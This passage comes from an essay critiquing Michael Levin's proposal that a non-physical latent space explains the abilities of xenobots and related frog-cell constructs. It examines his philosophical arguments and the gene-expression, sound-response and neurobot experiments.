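The later abstract also emphasizes engineered beings with no history of selection more. But Levin told Resnik that he was not trying to argue for Platonism from xenobots, which he thought would be very hard to do. He believes in non-physical facts because of mathematics, and xenobots are his reason for asking whether the space contains anything besides mathematics.

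### Getting more than anyone put in

Levin calls a useful property a free lunch if no selection or design was needed to produce it. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm is searching for a flat triangular brace with angles of 60, 50 and 70 degrees. Once it has found the first two, it gets the third free, without searching for it, because the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees.

Levin gave Resnik a biological example. A voltage-gated ion channel is a pore that opens or closes depending on the voltage across a cell's membrane, so it can act as part of a logic switch. A NAND switch, for example, is off only when both its inputs are on. If the same signal goes to both inputs, the switch reverses it, and with enough NAND switches an engineer can build any other logical operation. Evolution didn't have to make that true, but it would still have to produce the wiring.

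In *Free Lunches*, a talk to philosophers, Levin showed a Halley plot, an elaborate picture that comes from a very short equation. His example was roughly z³ + 7 = 0, which has three solutions if z can be a complex number, meaning a point on a plane. Halley's method looks for them by repeating one rule:

new z = z(z³ − 14) / (2z³ − 7)

Almost every starting point leads to one of the three solutions. If a computer colours each starting point by the solution it reaches, the borders between the colours show new detail at every magnification. The picture follows from the rule, and Levin points out that neither physics nor selection explains why it looks the way it does.

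### What the constructs do, and who paid for it

The argument from free lunches to xenobots has five steps:

1. Xenobots and anthrobots have specific abilities.
2. Selection, design and training did not set those abilities.
3. Mathematical facts shape physical outcomes without being physical facts.
4. The space that contains those facts also contains patterns of form and behaviour.
5. So patterns from the space explain the constructs' abilities.

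Levin's descriptions of the abilities sometimes go beyond the experiments. In the talk, he says that anthrobots find a scratch in a layer of neurons, travel down it and join the neurons across the gap, but this description combines two separate experiments. Xenobots do heal cuts and become round again, but a clump of sticky cells would tend to do that anyway. So it isn't clear that there are set points to explain.

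It would also help to know how surprising the abilities are. One measure is

surprise = log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability that ordinary cell biology gave to the result beforehand. Levin notes that separated frog cells could have died, crawled apart or formed a flat layer instead of a ball. If all four outcomes were equally likely, the ball would carry 2 bits of surprise. If the cells' known stickiness made a ball 90 per cent likely, it would carry only 0.15 bits. Levin told Resnik that quantifying the information gained is critical, and that it is harder in biology than in simple computer models. Without a value for p, a likely result can seem as remarkable as an unlikely one.

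Levin supports the second premise by asking when anyone put in the effort to produce the constructs' abilities. He lists three kinds of effort (designing, selecting and training) and says that none of them produced xenobots. This isn't true of the muscle-driven walkers, but it is nearly true of the swimmers and anthrobots.

An obvious reply is that frog cells acquired the ability to make xenobots while selection was making frogs. Levin thinks this explanation undermines evolutionary theory, which is supposed to tie an animal's features closely to its past environments. That tie seems to be lost if a second, quite different set of features can arise at the same time.

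But the theory ties only selected features to the past, so it allows a body to do things it was not selected to do. In one of Levin's own examples, a man put a turtle on a small skateboard, and it could suddenly keep up with a cat. Its ancestors had not been selected for riding skateboards. For the turtle, the extra speed was a free lunch in Levin's sense, but it has an ordinary physical explanation. The turtle pushed with its legs as usual, and the wheels reduced the friction.

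Running a computation unavoidably uses energy. According to a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A xenobot's yolk supplies the energy for whatever its cells do, including any computing. But no known law requires that work be done to design an ability before it can appear. Levin is right that selection did not pick out the swimmers' abilities, but it doesn't follow that the design work was done in another realm.

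### Prime numbers and cicadas

Levin's case for non-physical facts begins with what happens when someone keeps asking why. Some North American cicadas come out of the ground every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that prime numbers make it hard for predators with shorter cycles to keep meeting them. If a predator and a cicada both appear this year, they next appear together after:

| Predator's cycle | 12-year cicada | 13-year cicada |
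|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 26 years |
| 3 years | 12 years | 39 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 52 years |
| 6 years | 12 years | 78 years |

A biologist can explain why meeting predators is bad for cicadas, but Levin says you have to go to the mathematics department to learn why 13 is prime.

He has a thought experiment for people who think that mathematics is just part of physics or a human invention. The idea that the speed of light may drift over billions of years doesn't trouble them, but they call it impossible that a distant digit of e (2.718...) may drift too. This is good evidence that mathematical facts are more secure than physical ones and that we can't alter them at will, but not that they exist somewhere or act on anything. The value of e follows from its definition, so a number with a different digit wouldn't be e.

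*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), a long critical blog essay, holds that mathematics describes physical events and does not cause them. In a sunflower, one of its examples, each new seed forms where there is most room, about 137.5 degrees around from the last one. At 120 degrees, every third seed would lie on the same line, with wasted space between the lines. We can use geometry to work out which angle packs best, but the plant's growing tip puts the seeds there.

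The essay is less convincing about the Halley plot. Its reply is that fractal shapes in nature have long physical histories, which is true of lungs and coastlines, but Levin was talking about the equation, and he is right that its pattern doesn't depend on any physical history. To apply this to a xenobot, he would have to explain what connects the mathematics to the cells. In the examples we understand, a physical process makes the connection, and physical facts also determine which mathematics applies. The brace's third angle is 70 degrees only because the brace is flat. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles.

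Levin's reply depends on what he means by a cause, which he defines in two ways in his summary. The first definition is that A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. The second, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is that A causes B if changing A would have changed B. He believes that patterns from the space meet both definitions.

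Mathematical facts don't easily meet the second definition. Levin calls them non-physical because nothing anyone does can change them, so no experiment could make 13 stop being prime and test the effect on cicadas. Comparing 13-year cicadas with 12-year ones changes only the insects. Mathematical facts meet the first definition more easily, but a physicalist can also agree that the best explanation of the cicadas' life cycles mentions prime numbers. If that is all "cause" means, the claim that non-physical patterns cause things is much less radical than it sounds.

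This also affects how Levin answers an old objection to dualism, that a non-physical mind would have no way to move a physical body. He openly calls his model dualist, but says the problem dates back to Pythagoras, because mathematical truths already affect physical things. That answer works only if mathematical truths affect physical things in the sense the objection concerns, by making them move. Levin also told Resnik that anyone who zooms in on these systems will see only ordinary chemistry. If so, every cilium that beats would have done so through chemistry alone.

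### Order without selection, and without minds

Other biologists have argued that living things get some of their order without selection. In the 1960s, Stuart Kauffman simulated networks of genes connected at random. Each gene was either on or off, and a randomly chosen rule set its next state from the states of two genes. A network of 100 genes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but such networks usually settle into a short cycle of states and often return to it after a single gene is switched. Kauffman later called this "order for free" and suggested that the cycles correspond to cell types.

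Levin describes a similar finding from his own laboratory. Molecular networks with as few as four components can learn to associate one signal with another. Training also makes a network more integrated, on a measure of how much the whole does beyond its parts, and the gain remains after the network is made to forget. Random networks do this too, and biological ones are only a little better. Levin calls the effect "a free gift from mathematics". The result supports Kauffman's point that order can be common among networks that nobody selected. It doesn't require a mind in a latent space, and Levin says it is very clear how the networks learn.

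D'Arcy Wentworth Thompson looked for order in physical forces. In *On Growth and Form* (1917), he showed that a simple change of coordinates can turn a drawing of one species into a fair likeness of a related one. For some fish, it is enough to slide each point sideways in proportion to its height:

(x, y) → (x + ky, y)

Thompson also compared living shapes with drops and soap films. A sphere has the smallest surface for its volume, and a cube of the same volume has 24 per cent more. If the cells of a clump pull together to reduce its exposed surface, the clump will tend to become round. Roundness is the closest thing a xenobot clearly has to a feature that needs no selection or design of its own, because it requires only a mathematical fact about spheres and a physical fact about cells.

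Both sides cite Thompson in support. *Constraint, Not Ingression* uses his drawings as evidence that growth under physical forces allows far fewer forms than we can imagine. Resnik, who was planning a paper with Levin on a variant of the proposal, sees mathematics as both a constraint and a source of possibilities for evolution to explore. Levin puts more weight on the second role. He thinks mathematics mostly limits what happens in physics, while living things exploit it.

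That difference is mainly in emphasis, since the fact that limits the brace's third angle also shortens the search. Levin differs more from Kauffman and Thompson in what he thinks the space contains. Their mathematics describes networks and shapes, and it has physical effects through gene switching or surface tension. Levin also includes patterns that have goals or can learn, which neither of them needed.

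### From numbers to minds

The fourth premise is therefore the least secure. Levin defends it by arguing that mathematicians should not be the only people to explore the space. He thinks restricting the space to mathematics is an arbitrary assumption that we should test.

The evidence for mathematical facts doesn't support the extension he proposes. Anyone who starts from the same axioms can prove that 13 is prime without looking at a cicada. But biologists have to watch xenobots to learn how they circle, because nobody can derive it from axioms. The "pattern" may therefore be only another name for what they saw.

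In *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, Matthew Segall, a philosopher who works on Whitehead, compares Levin's space with Whitehead's account of possibility. He suggests that for Whitehead, possibilities form a continuum and become distinct only when actual events select among them. If Levin's space instead held finished patterns, a new construct would only reveal a pattern that already existed.

Levin can answer that the active patterns are not finished. In *Free Lunches*, he says that patterns of body and behaviour are not eternal, and suspects that they change through conditioning and other kinds of learning. This leaves room for novelty but weakens the comparison with mathematics, because his best reason for calling mathematical facts non-physical was that nothing can change them. If patterns of behaviour can change, he needs another reason to put them in the same space as mathematical facts.

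The blog essay's main objection to the minds is "cognitive inflation". If every physical thing has some degree of mind, having a mind no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Levin accepts the premise, and told his audience that he wasn't sure there was any dead matter. But a property that everything has can still be informative if it comes in degrees. Every object has a temperature, for example, and it is still useful to measure it. Levin says we should ask what kind of mind a thing has and how much, which is reasonable, but he needs a way to measure this.

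According to *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger criticises Levin on other grounds, because he thinks Levin exaggerates the importance of electrical signals in development and especially in evolution. That criticism came before the preprint and doesn't settle whether the preprint is right, since Levin could be wrong about electricity and right about the latent space, or the other way round.

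### Why not just call it emergence?

Most scientists who accept free lunches would call them emergent. Simple parts follow physical laws, and together they sometimes do things that are hard to foresee. On this view, the behavior of a swimming ball of frog skin needs no source beyond its parts and those laws, although we may have trouble working out the details.

Levin admits that he can't disprove this. He told Resnik that the choice is metaphysical, and that he finds emergence "defeatist and anti-science". He thinks it leaves scientists recording one surprise after another, while a structured space gives them something to map. That complaint fits poorly with the work of people like Kauffman, who studied random networks systematically and looked for general rules for their behavior. A scientist can expect emergent order to have a structure without supposing that the structure exists outside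 the physical world.

Levin also uses an example from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a group of five lit squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. People have built a working computer out of gliders, and he says that someone who believed only in individual squares would never have thought of it. He is right that the higher-level description is useful, but the glider's movement follows completely from the rules for the squares, so the example supports his opponents more than it supports him.

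Levin says that even if a perfect simulation of every frog cell produced a xenobot, it would show what happens but not why, much as playing through the glider's four steps doesn't explain gliders. He wants a map of the possible forms and a reason why the cells went to one of them and not another. That would be a better explanation than a simulation, but it could still turn out to be a theory of how cells stick, pull and signal.

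### What would count against it

In his summary, Levin gives the research programme three tasks: to measure how much the space provides beyond the effort that people or evolution put in, to sort the patterns into kinds, and to find out how a body's features determine which patterns appear in it.

He doesn't expect xenobots to settle the first question. He told Resnik that critics can always point to a mechanism nobody has found yet, because cells are so complicated. His group therefore looks for free lunches in very simple programs, including sorting algorithms, where every step is visible. It also builds robots that have no controller and take their signals from mathematical objects, bacteria or the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

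If the digits of e drive one robot, the control should be a robot with an identical body driven by the same digits in shuffled order. If both robots did the task equally well, the order of the digits would not matter, so e would not explain the performance.

For living constructs, the claim most open to testing is that the space has a structure that people can learn. Levin says that the idea has to lead to new experiments, because almost any result can be made to fit a theory afterwards. Before a laboratory built a new construct, one team could predict its behaviour from a map of the latent space, and another from what biologists know about its cells and shape. Each team would give a probability for every possible outcome. Over many constructs, the value of the map would be

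gain = average of log₂(p_map / p_bio)

where the two values of p are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. A gain of 1 bit would mean that the map typically gave the true outcome twice the probability. If the gain stayed at zero or below over a number of constructs that both teams had agreed in advance, the map would have failed by Levin's own standard of usefulness. He could still believe in the space, but xenobot researchers would have no reason to consult it.

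A positive gain would be impressive, but it would not show that the patterns are non-physical. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted undiscovered elements from gaps in his periodic table, and chemists later explained the table by atomic structure. To show that a pattern has an effect that the physical facts don't explain, an experimenter would have to change the pattern while leaving the body and its surroundings unchanged. Levin's view seems to allow this, since he thinks active patterns can change. But researchers can only reach a pattern through a physical interface, so it is hard to see how anyone could do the experiment.

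## Are the abilities new? Evidence from gene expression

A construct could have new genes, use a new combination of old genes, or behave in a new way. It helps to establish which of these apply before looking for a source of its new abilities.

Nobody claims that xenobots or anthrobots have new genes. According to *De novo gene birth*, a gene with no known relatives in other species may have arisen from scratch or changed so much that biologists no longer recognise its ancestor. Both processes take generations, whereas a xenobot forms in days from cells with an unedited genome.

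A new combination of active genes is more plausible. Skin cells and nerve cells have the same genes but copy different ones into RNA, and researchers can count the copies to see which genes a tissue is using. Frog cells in a xenobot might use a combination found nowhere in a frog.

New behaviour requires neither of these, since a xenobot could swim while using exactly the genes that tadpole skin uses.

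This research also uses the phrase "latent space", usually in a modest sense. Gumuskaya and colleagues begin their anthrobot paper by asking about the "latent space of possible functional morphologies" open to cells with a wild-type genome, meaning the range of bodies those cells could build. Someone who traces the constructs' abilities to the history of their cells can accept that such a range exists. The gene data would support Levin's non-physical space only if they showed something that the cells' known responses can't explain.

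### From 1,962 transcripts to 537

The main evidence on xenobots comes from *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, which Vaibhav Pai, Levin and colleagues published in April 2025. Seven days after cutting out the animal caps, they compared the simplest xenobots, which are uncarved balls of frog skin, with whole embryos of the same age. Of 28,009 RNA transcripts, 1,962 were more than four times as common in the xenobots and 5,053 were less than a quarter as common.

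Xenobots live in a saltier liquid than embryos do, so the team raised embryos in that liquid. Only six of about 24,500 transcripts changed, which makes salt an unlikely explanation. But an intact embryo has a sealed skin, while the inner face of a cut animal cap is exposed to the liquid until the ball closes. The control therefore doesn't rule out an effect on the cut tissue.

Most of the differences may arise simply because an embryo has many tissues that a xenobot lacks. Pai and colleagues did not analyse the 5,053 less common transcripts because they could not tell which ones the xenobot's cells had turned down and which belonged to missing tissues.

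The more common transcripts have the opposite problem. The tissue that forms skin makes up only about a tenth of the embryo. For any gene, the measured activity is roughly

reading = f × s + (1 − f) × r

where f is the share of the sample that is skin, s is the gene's activity in skin and r is its activity elsewhere. If a gene is active only in skin, r is 0. An embryo then gives a reading of 0.1s and a xenobot gives s, so the gene looks ten times as active in the xenobot even though no skin cell has changed what it does. That is well above the team's fourfold threshold.

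To remove such genes, the team used an atlas of gene activity in single cells from frog embryos:

| Step | Transcripts left |
|---|---|
| More than four times as common in xenobots | 1,962 |
| Remove genes active in the cells that give rise to skin | 1,742 |
| Identify unnamed genes from their human counterparts, then drop duplicates and genes still unidentified | 1,078 |
| Remove genes active in ciliated, mucus-secreting and salt-regulating cells | 795 |
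| Keep those that match a human gene | 537 |

The atlas came from embryos at stage 22 of development instead of stage 35, because no atlas existed for the right age. If ordinary skin switches on a gene between those stages, the gene passes through the filter and looks specific to xenobots. Pai and colleagues reply that skin cells have already specialised by stage 22. *The histone H4K20 methyltransferase SUV4-20H1/KMT5B is required for multiciliated cell differentiation* gives this some support by placing the major changes in developing animal caps even earlier. But the 537 transcripts are only about 2 per cent of those measured, so fairly small changes in maturing skin could account for many of them. The last round of removing skin-cell genes also did not cover small secretory cells, one of the four cell types in tadpole skin.

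Some ordinary skin genes seem to have passed the filter. Genes for cilia and their motor proteins were still prominent among the 537, even after the team had removed every gene that the atlas recorded in ciliated cells. Pai and colleagues note that ciliated cells are more than twice as dense on xenobots as on embryos of the same age, and suggest that xenobots may also replace them faster. Faster replacement might explain some of the result, but a higher density of the same cells would mainly raise the expression of genes that the filter had already removed. The atlas therefore probably missed some genes that ciliated cells normally use.

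### What the altered genes might be doing

The 537 also include genes for building tissue, for immune and stress responses, and for making glucose from substances other than sugar. Some of the metabolic genes are typical of the liver, which a xenobot doesn't have. Pai and colleagues suggest that xenobots need to manage their energy because most of an embryo's yolk is in the half that the researchers leave behind. The combination of active genes may be new, but it still fits the view that the cells' history explains what xenobots can do, because frogs have always faced injury and hunger, when these genes would be needed.

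Genes that become more active after an animal dies made up 3.5 per cent of the 537 genes, or about 19, compared with 1.6 per cent of the skin genes that the team used as a control. Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells may have experienced the making of the xenobot as the death of their parent organism. But these genes are mostly involved in immunity, stress and insulin signalling, and injured tissue with little food might use them without any information about what had happened to the embryo.

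The paper concludes that a changed body and a new way of life were enough to strongly alter gene activity. The experiment can't separate these causes from the surgery, because cutting out the tissue removed it from the embryo's signals, injured it, made it round and let it swim, all at once. A better experiment would compare xenobots with skin taken from embryos of the same age and frozen immediately, and with animal caps kept flat. *Single-cell morphodynamics predict cell fate decisions during mucociliary epithelial differentiation* describes such caps, which stick to coated glass and develop the full range of skin cells much as an embryo does. Like xenobots, these caps are separated from the rest of the embryo, but they can't become swimming balls. If they used the same 537 genes, the new body would not be the cause.

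### Ancient genes and missing tissues

Pai and colleagues also estimated how old the active genes were. They used phylostratigraphy, which involves searching for relatives of each frog gene in more and more distant species. A gene with a relative in sponges must be at least as old as the common ancestor of frogs and sponges. The genes that were more active in xenobots were more likely than ordinary skin genes to date from early in animal evolution, before there were vertebrates. Pai and colleagues suggest that cells freed from an organism can "tap into their evolutionary history".

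If that is right, it supports the second view better than Levin's. A cell with a long evolutionary history should have access to genes that selection has kept for hundreds of millions of years. These genes also need not have been dormant, because ordinary frog cells constantly use ancient genes to copy DNA and release energy.

The choice of control genes may have produced much of the shift. The team made its list of genes special to xenobots by removing skin genes, and then compared the list with skin genes. Any group of frog genes that isn't typical of skin might look old in that comparison. A random sample of other active frog genes would be a fairer control.

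The dating method also has a known bias. According to *Strong evidence for the adaptive walk model of gene evolution*, searches can miss distant relatives of short or rapidly changing genes, which makes those genes look younger than they are. *Systematic errors in orthology inference and their effects on evolutionary analyses* found the same problem in simulations, where every increase in the speed of evolution made human genes look younger on average. If skin genes change faster than the genes on the xenobot list, the listed genes will look older relative to skin genes than they are.

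Among the 537 genes on the list, the team found none that are typical of the missing germ layers, the early layers that form muscle, gut and most other internal organs, and none of the main genes that lay out the body's axes. Pai and colleagues conclude that xenobots probably don't turn skin cells into the tissues they have lost. If this conclusion were secure, it would count against the idea that the cells are still trying to build a frog.

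But the test was almost certain to find nothing. The list included only genes that were more than four times as active in a xenobot as in a whole embryo, and the embryo had muscle and a gut. Even if a tenth of a xenobot's cells had turned into muscle, the muscle genes would probably still not have made the list. Checking whether those genes were active in xenobots at all, or looking for the cells under a microscope, would be much more informative.

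### Fifty xenobots in one sample

A xenobot contains very little RNA, so the team pooled 50 of them for each of the three xenobot samples. Each embryo sample contained ten embryos. The paper nevertheless reports that individual xenobots vary more than individual embryos, and suggests that their cells are trying out different patterns of gene activity to cope with an unfamiliar body.

No individual xenobot was measured separately, so this claim depends on a calculation. The differences between pools have two possible sources:

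(spread between pools)² = b² + σ²/n

Here σ is the spread between individuals, n is the number in each pool, and b stands for differences that affect a whole pool, such as the parents, the day of the surgery or the handling of the RNA. Pooling more individuals reduces the second term but not b.

Pai and colleagues assumed that b was zero. They estimated σ by multiplying the spread between pools by √n, which is about 7.1 for xenobots and 3.2 for embryos. The estimated spread averaged 2.61 times a gene's average activity in xenobots and 1.25 times in embryos. Dividing those figures by the same square roots gives 0.37 for the xenobot pools and 0.40 for the embryo pools, so the pools that the team measured varied by about the same amount on average.

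If b is zero, the calculation is correct, and equal variation between pools of such different sizes means that individual xenobots vary more. But if most of the variation comes from b, the pools should vary about equally whatever their size, and the multiplication creates a twofold difference that isn't there. A separate statistical analysis placed the three xenobot samples further apart than the three embryo samples, but it can't show whether individuals or whole batches differed.

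Measuring single xenobots on several days would settle more. If the cells try different patterns of gene activity until one works, the differences between xenobots should grow after the surgery and then shrink. Levin might welcome that result as evidence that different routes lead to the same end. But it would not show what sets the end, because a cell could keep changing its gene activity until its stress fell and then stop, without any pattern outside the cell guiding it.

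### Seven xenobots on a loudspeaker

The most surprising group among the 537 genes was linked to hearing and sensing movement. Unlike most of the gene findings, this one led to a test of behaviour. The team put a dish on a loudspeaker and played a steady 300 Hz tone, roughly the D above middle C, which had produced the strongest response in an earlier trial. They turned the volume down until they could see no movement in the liquid. They filmed each xenobot for ten minutes before the tone, ten minutes during it and ten minutes after.

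All seven xenobots in the main group were mature and could swim. They had been circling, but during the tone they moved in straighter lines or wide arcs, and their top speed increased significantly. Afterwards they went back to circling. Nine one-day-old xenobots, about the same size but still without cilia, did not move. So the vibration wasn't simply carrying the xenobots around the dish, although it could still have changed how a swimming xenobot touched the floor or how its cilia pushed the water.

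The other control used five embryos of the same age as the mature xenobots. Embryos at that stage can also move with their muscles, so the team anaesthetised them with tricaine, leaving only the gliding produced by their cilia. The tone had no significant effect on the embryos. Pai and colleagues take this as evidence that the vibration doesn't disturb cilia in general. They also write that xenobots are sensitive to sound while embryos of the same age are not.

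Tricaine makes the second claim hard to defend. In *Efficacy of Tricaine Methanesulfonate (MS-222) as an Anesthetic Agent*, Ramlochansingh, Branoner and colleagues (2014) tested the same concentration, 0.05 per cent, on preparations from *Xenopus* tadpoles. Within 15 minutes it completely silenced the nerves from the balance organs and from the lateral line, a set of skin organs that detect movement in water. Those tadpoles were much older than the embryos in the sound test, so the effect might not be the same. Still, because the anaesthetic blocks sensory nerves, an embryo that doesn't react to vibration under it may well react without it.

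The control is more useful for the first claim, because the embryos' cilia were still beating. But five embryos is a small sample, and an embryo's larger, longer body might be harder to disturb than a small ball.

The simplest improvement would be to give tricaine to mature xenobots as well. If they still responded to the tone, the drug would be less likely to explain why the embryos didn't. Another option is pancuronium, which Ramlochansingh and colleagues found stopped the tadpoles' eye movements without changing the nerve signals to the eye muscles. If it worked in whole embryos, it might stop them swimming without numbing them.

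### Hearing genes without ears

Even if xenobots do respond to sound and undrugged embryos don't, the hearing genes may not be responsible. The team did not block any of these genes to see whether the response disappeared. One of them, *GJB2*, makes channels between neighbouring cells, and in humans it is active in the skin as well as the ear. Another, the gene for stereocilin, is more closely linked to the ear's sensory cells, so it would be a better gene to block first.

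A gene's name can also mislead, especially when researchers identify frog genes from their human counterparts. *Trefoil Factor Family (TFF) Modules Are Characteristic Constituents of Separate Mucin Complexes* mentions a frog mucus protein that biologists used to call "Otogelin-like", after a protein of the inner ear. According to *Frog Skin Innate Immune Defences*, it forms a protective layer of mucus 6 micrometres thick on tadpoles' skin. It has nothing to do with hearing in tadpoles, so it shows how an ordinary skin gene could end up in a group of hearing genes like that of Pai and colleagues, although they don't give it as an example.

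The second view can explain a real response to sound fairly easily. Pai and colleagues point out that coral larvae, which have no nervous system and swim with cilia, move towards the sounds of reefs. Sensing vibration without nerves may therefore be a very old animal ability, or cilia may simply be sensitive to vibration. Neither this view nor Levin's predicted that xenobots would change from moving in circles to moving in arcs at 300 Hz. The speaker was under the whole dish, so the xenobots had nothing to approach or avoid, and the test can't show that they had a goal, only that they reacted.

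### Nerve cells inside a ball of skin

Neurobots add nerve cells as a second tissue. Researchers already knew that animal cap cells from frog embryos become nerve cells if they are separated and kept apart for at least three hours. Fotowat and colleagues separated cells from about 50 embryos, waited, let them clump together again, and put the clumps inside fresh animal caps before the caps closed. For comparison, they made "sham" neurobots the same way but let the cells rejoin within half an hour, too soon for them to become nerve cells.

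The implanted cells became active neurons, and a stain showed a protein typical of junctions between neurons. Fotowat and colleagues tracked the cells' activity with a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron fires. Distant cells sometimes brightened together, though they accept that this could be due to chance.

In the Wyss Institute's *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system*, Fotowat says that a nervous system "reshapes" a neurobot's form and function. The evidence on form is good. Neurobots were larger and longer than ordinary xenobots, while sham controls were not. Neurobots with more nerve growth also tended to be less round.

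The evidence on movement is weaker. The team filmed 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary xenobots for half an hour each and found no significant difference in distance travelled, average speed or area covered. The neurobots' paths were more complex (p = 0.039). The complexity score counted the separate rhythms in a path, so a steady circle scored 1 and a body that stayed still scored 0. Six ordinary xenobots stayed still, compared with one neurobot, which may explain part of the difference in complexity.

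The shams also had more complex paths than ordinary xenobots, but the difference was not significant. Fotowat and colleagues conclude that something other than nerve signals must explain at least part of the complexity of the neurobots' paths. One candidate is the layout of the cilia, since neurobots had fewer ciliated cells for their size. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not have significantly more complex paths than those with less.

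A drug test gives somewhat better evidence that the neurons matter. The team put 16 neurobots and 16 ordinary xenobots in PTZ, a drug that causes seizures in animals by blocking a calming signal between neurons. The paths of all but two of the ordinary xenobots became simpler, while those of most neurobots became more complex. The difference between the groups was significant. But ordinary xenobots have no neurons, so the drug must also act on something else, possibly the cells that secrete mucus. The test also did not include shams, and four of the neurobots had grown up in another drug that encourages nerve growth. Fotowat and colleagues propose a more convincing test, which is to switch the neurons on and off with light in the same neurobot and measure the flow from its cilia.

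If that worked, it would be a new behaviour in an important sense, because nobody has shown that nerves control the cilia on a tadpole's skin. The parts would still be familiar, since frog neurons normally signal to other cells and tadpole cilia already respond to serotonin. Nobody yet knows how the neurons arrange themselves, and Fotowat told Advanced Science News (*Scientists build living ‘neurobots’ that grow their own neural networks*) that the team doesn't understand what guides them. If a pattern in Levin's latent space specified a nervous system for neurobots, one might expect their nervous systems to share a plan. None has appeared, though placing the implants by hand could obscure one.

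### Genes for an eye

Compared with ordinary xenobots, neurobots had 6,774 genes that were more active and 3,578 that were less active. Shams had only 1,733 and 1,429. Most of the strongest increases in neurobots were in genes for building nerves and sending signals between them, as expected after adding neurons.

The paper also reports that over 54 per cent of the more active genes belong to the two oldest age classes, which frogs share with all living things or with all organisms whose cells have a nucleus. As with the anthrobots, this figure means little unless we know what share of all the animal's genes is that old. Gene expression in Pai and colleagues' xenobots shifted towards a later period, when animal life began, so the two results don't clearly show a return to the same evolutionary period.

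The claim that neurobots vary more in their gene activity has the same weakness as the claim about xenobots. Fotowat and colleagues also multiplied the variation by the square root of the pool size, and the neurobot pools were about twice as large as the others. This difference in pool size alone would raise the neurobots' figure by nearly half if most of the variation came from whole batches.

Unexpectedly, a large group of genes for vision was much more active in neurobots than in ordinary xenobots or shams. It included genes for rhodopsin and for the pigments that detect red and violet light. Other groups contained genes used in the lens and retina. The shams did not show the same increase, so putting extra cells inside a ball of skin can't by itself explain it.

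In a normal embryo, the retina grows out from the developing brain, so frog cells that have started to become nervous tissue already have a route to becoming eye cells. The second view can therefore explain why vision genes become active when researchers add nerve cells but not when they add skin. But RNA for a light-sensitive pigment doesn't show that the cells have made the pigment or connected it to anything that affects movement.

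Fotowat and colleagues have not yet tested whether neurobots respond to light. Researchers have made eyeless tadpoles sensitive to light by inducing eyes on their tails, which is some reason to think neurobots could respond too. But those tadpoles, unlike neurobots, had brains and muscles selected to work together.

A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could film neurobots, shams and ordinary xenobots in darkness and under a dim light that didn't warm the water, then repeat the experiment with neurobots whose pigment genes they had blocked. If only the unblocked neurobots changed their movement in the light, old vision genes would be producing a new behaviour. The second view allows for that result but doesn't predict whether the neurobots would speed up, stop or turn towards the light. To improve on that view, Levin's map of the latent space should predict the response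 before researchers run the experiment.

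## Comparison with organoids, gastruloids and cell aggregates

Other groups of cells besides xenobots and anthrobots can organise themselves outside a body. For more than a century, biologists have separated embryos, sponges and small polyps such as hydras into loose cells, which sometimes rebuild skin, a body axis or a whole animal. As wholes, these groups have no selection history either. For example, no hydra descends from a pellet of cells taken from several other hydras.

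The puzzle about goals depends on which end state the cells reach. Some end states, such as tadpole skin, are typical of the species. Selection can explain why cells reach a typical state even by an unusual route, because ancestors that failed to form it left fewer offspring. Other end states are atypical, meaning that no ancestor had them. An atypical form that merely lasts is little evidence of a goal, since a lump of clay also keeps its shape. But if cells returned to an atypical form after several kinds of damage, selection for that form could not explain the return, and Levin's question about where set points come from would be harder to answer.

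### Frog caps without their outer layer

An animal cap becomes skin by default, but developmental biologists have spent decades steering it towards other tissues. In *Programming Pluripotent Precursor Cells Derived from Xenopus Embryos*, Borchers and Pieler (2010) describe how injected RNA or added proteins can turn the same cells into nervous tissue or into tissues that form muscle and gut.

*Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis* tested how reliably the default outcome occurs when part of the tissue is missing. The researchers peeled off the outer layer of the cap and let the deeper cells clump together in a non-stick tube. In an embryo, only the outer layer produces mucus-secreting cells, one of the main cell types in skin, so the clumps had lost the normal source of these cells.

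The clumps formed skin even without the embryos' outer layer. After five hours, about 10 per cent of a clump's surface looked like skin, and by 24 hours mature skin covered the whole clump. To check for leftover outer cells, the team dyed the outer layer of some embryos before removing it, and found no dyed cells in the clumps. The result held for 24 clumps, the smallest made from half a cap and the largest from four.

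This is a better example of plasticity in Levin and Resnik's sense than anything in the xenobot experiments, because the cells reached the normal end state by a route that embryos don't use. But the end state is ordinary frog skin, and the study found much of the mechanism. The clumps stiffened during the first six hours. Drugs that stopped the cells from contracting largely prevented new skin from forming, while a protein that made them contract harder increased its area 4.6-fold. The researchers propose that cells exposed at the surface respond to the stiffness of the tissue around them. Each cell could do this without information about the shape of the whole clump.

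The study appeared in January 2020 and bears directly on the 2021 replication experiment, in which the xenobot team also discarded the outer layer before scattering loose cells in the dish. Biologists therefore already had good reason to expect that a clump of such cells would grow ciliated skin. The 2021 experiment also showed that swimming xenobots could gather the cells into clumps, and that the new balls could swim.

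Frog skin also restores some of its parts after damage. In *Mechanisms of cilia regeneration in Xenopus multiciliated epithelium in vivo* (2025), researchers used a chemical solution to strip the cilia from whole embryos of a related frog in 10 to 15 seconds. The cilia began to regrow within an hour and reached normal length by six hours.

A cap's overall shape is much less fixed than its skin. A cap with nothing to stick to becomes a ball, and the caps on coated glass in *Single-cell morphodynamics predict cell fate decisions during mucociliary epithelial differentiation* (2026) flattened into sheets, but both form the same kind of skin.

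### Airway balls, triangles and diamonds

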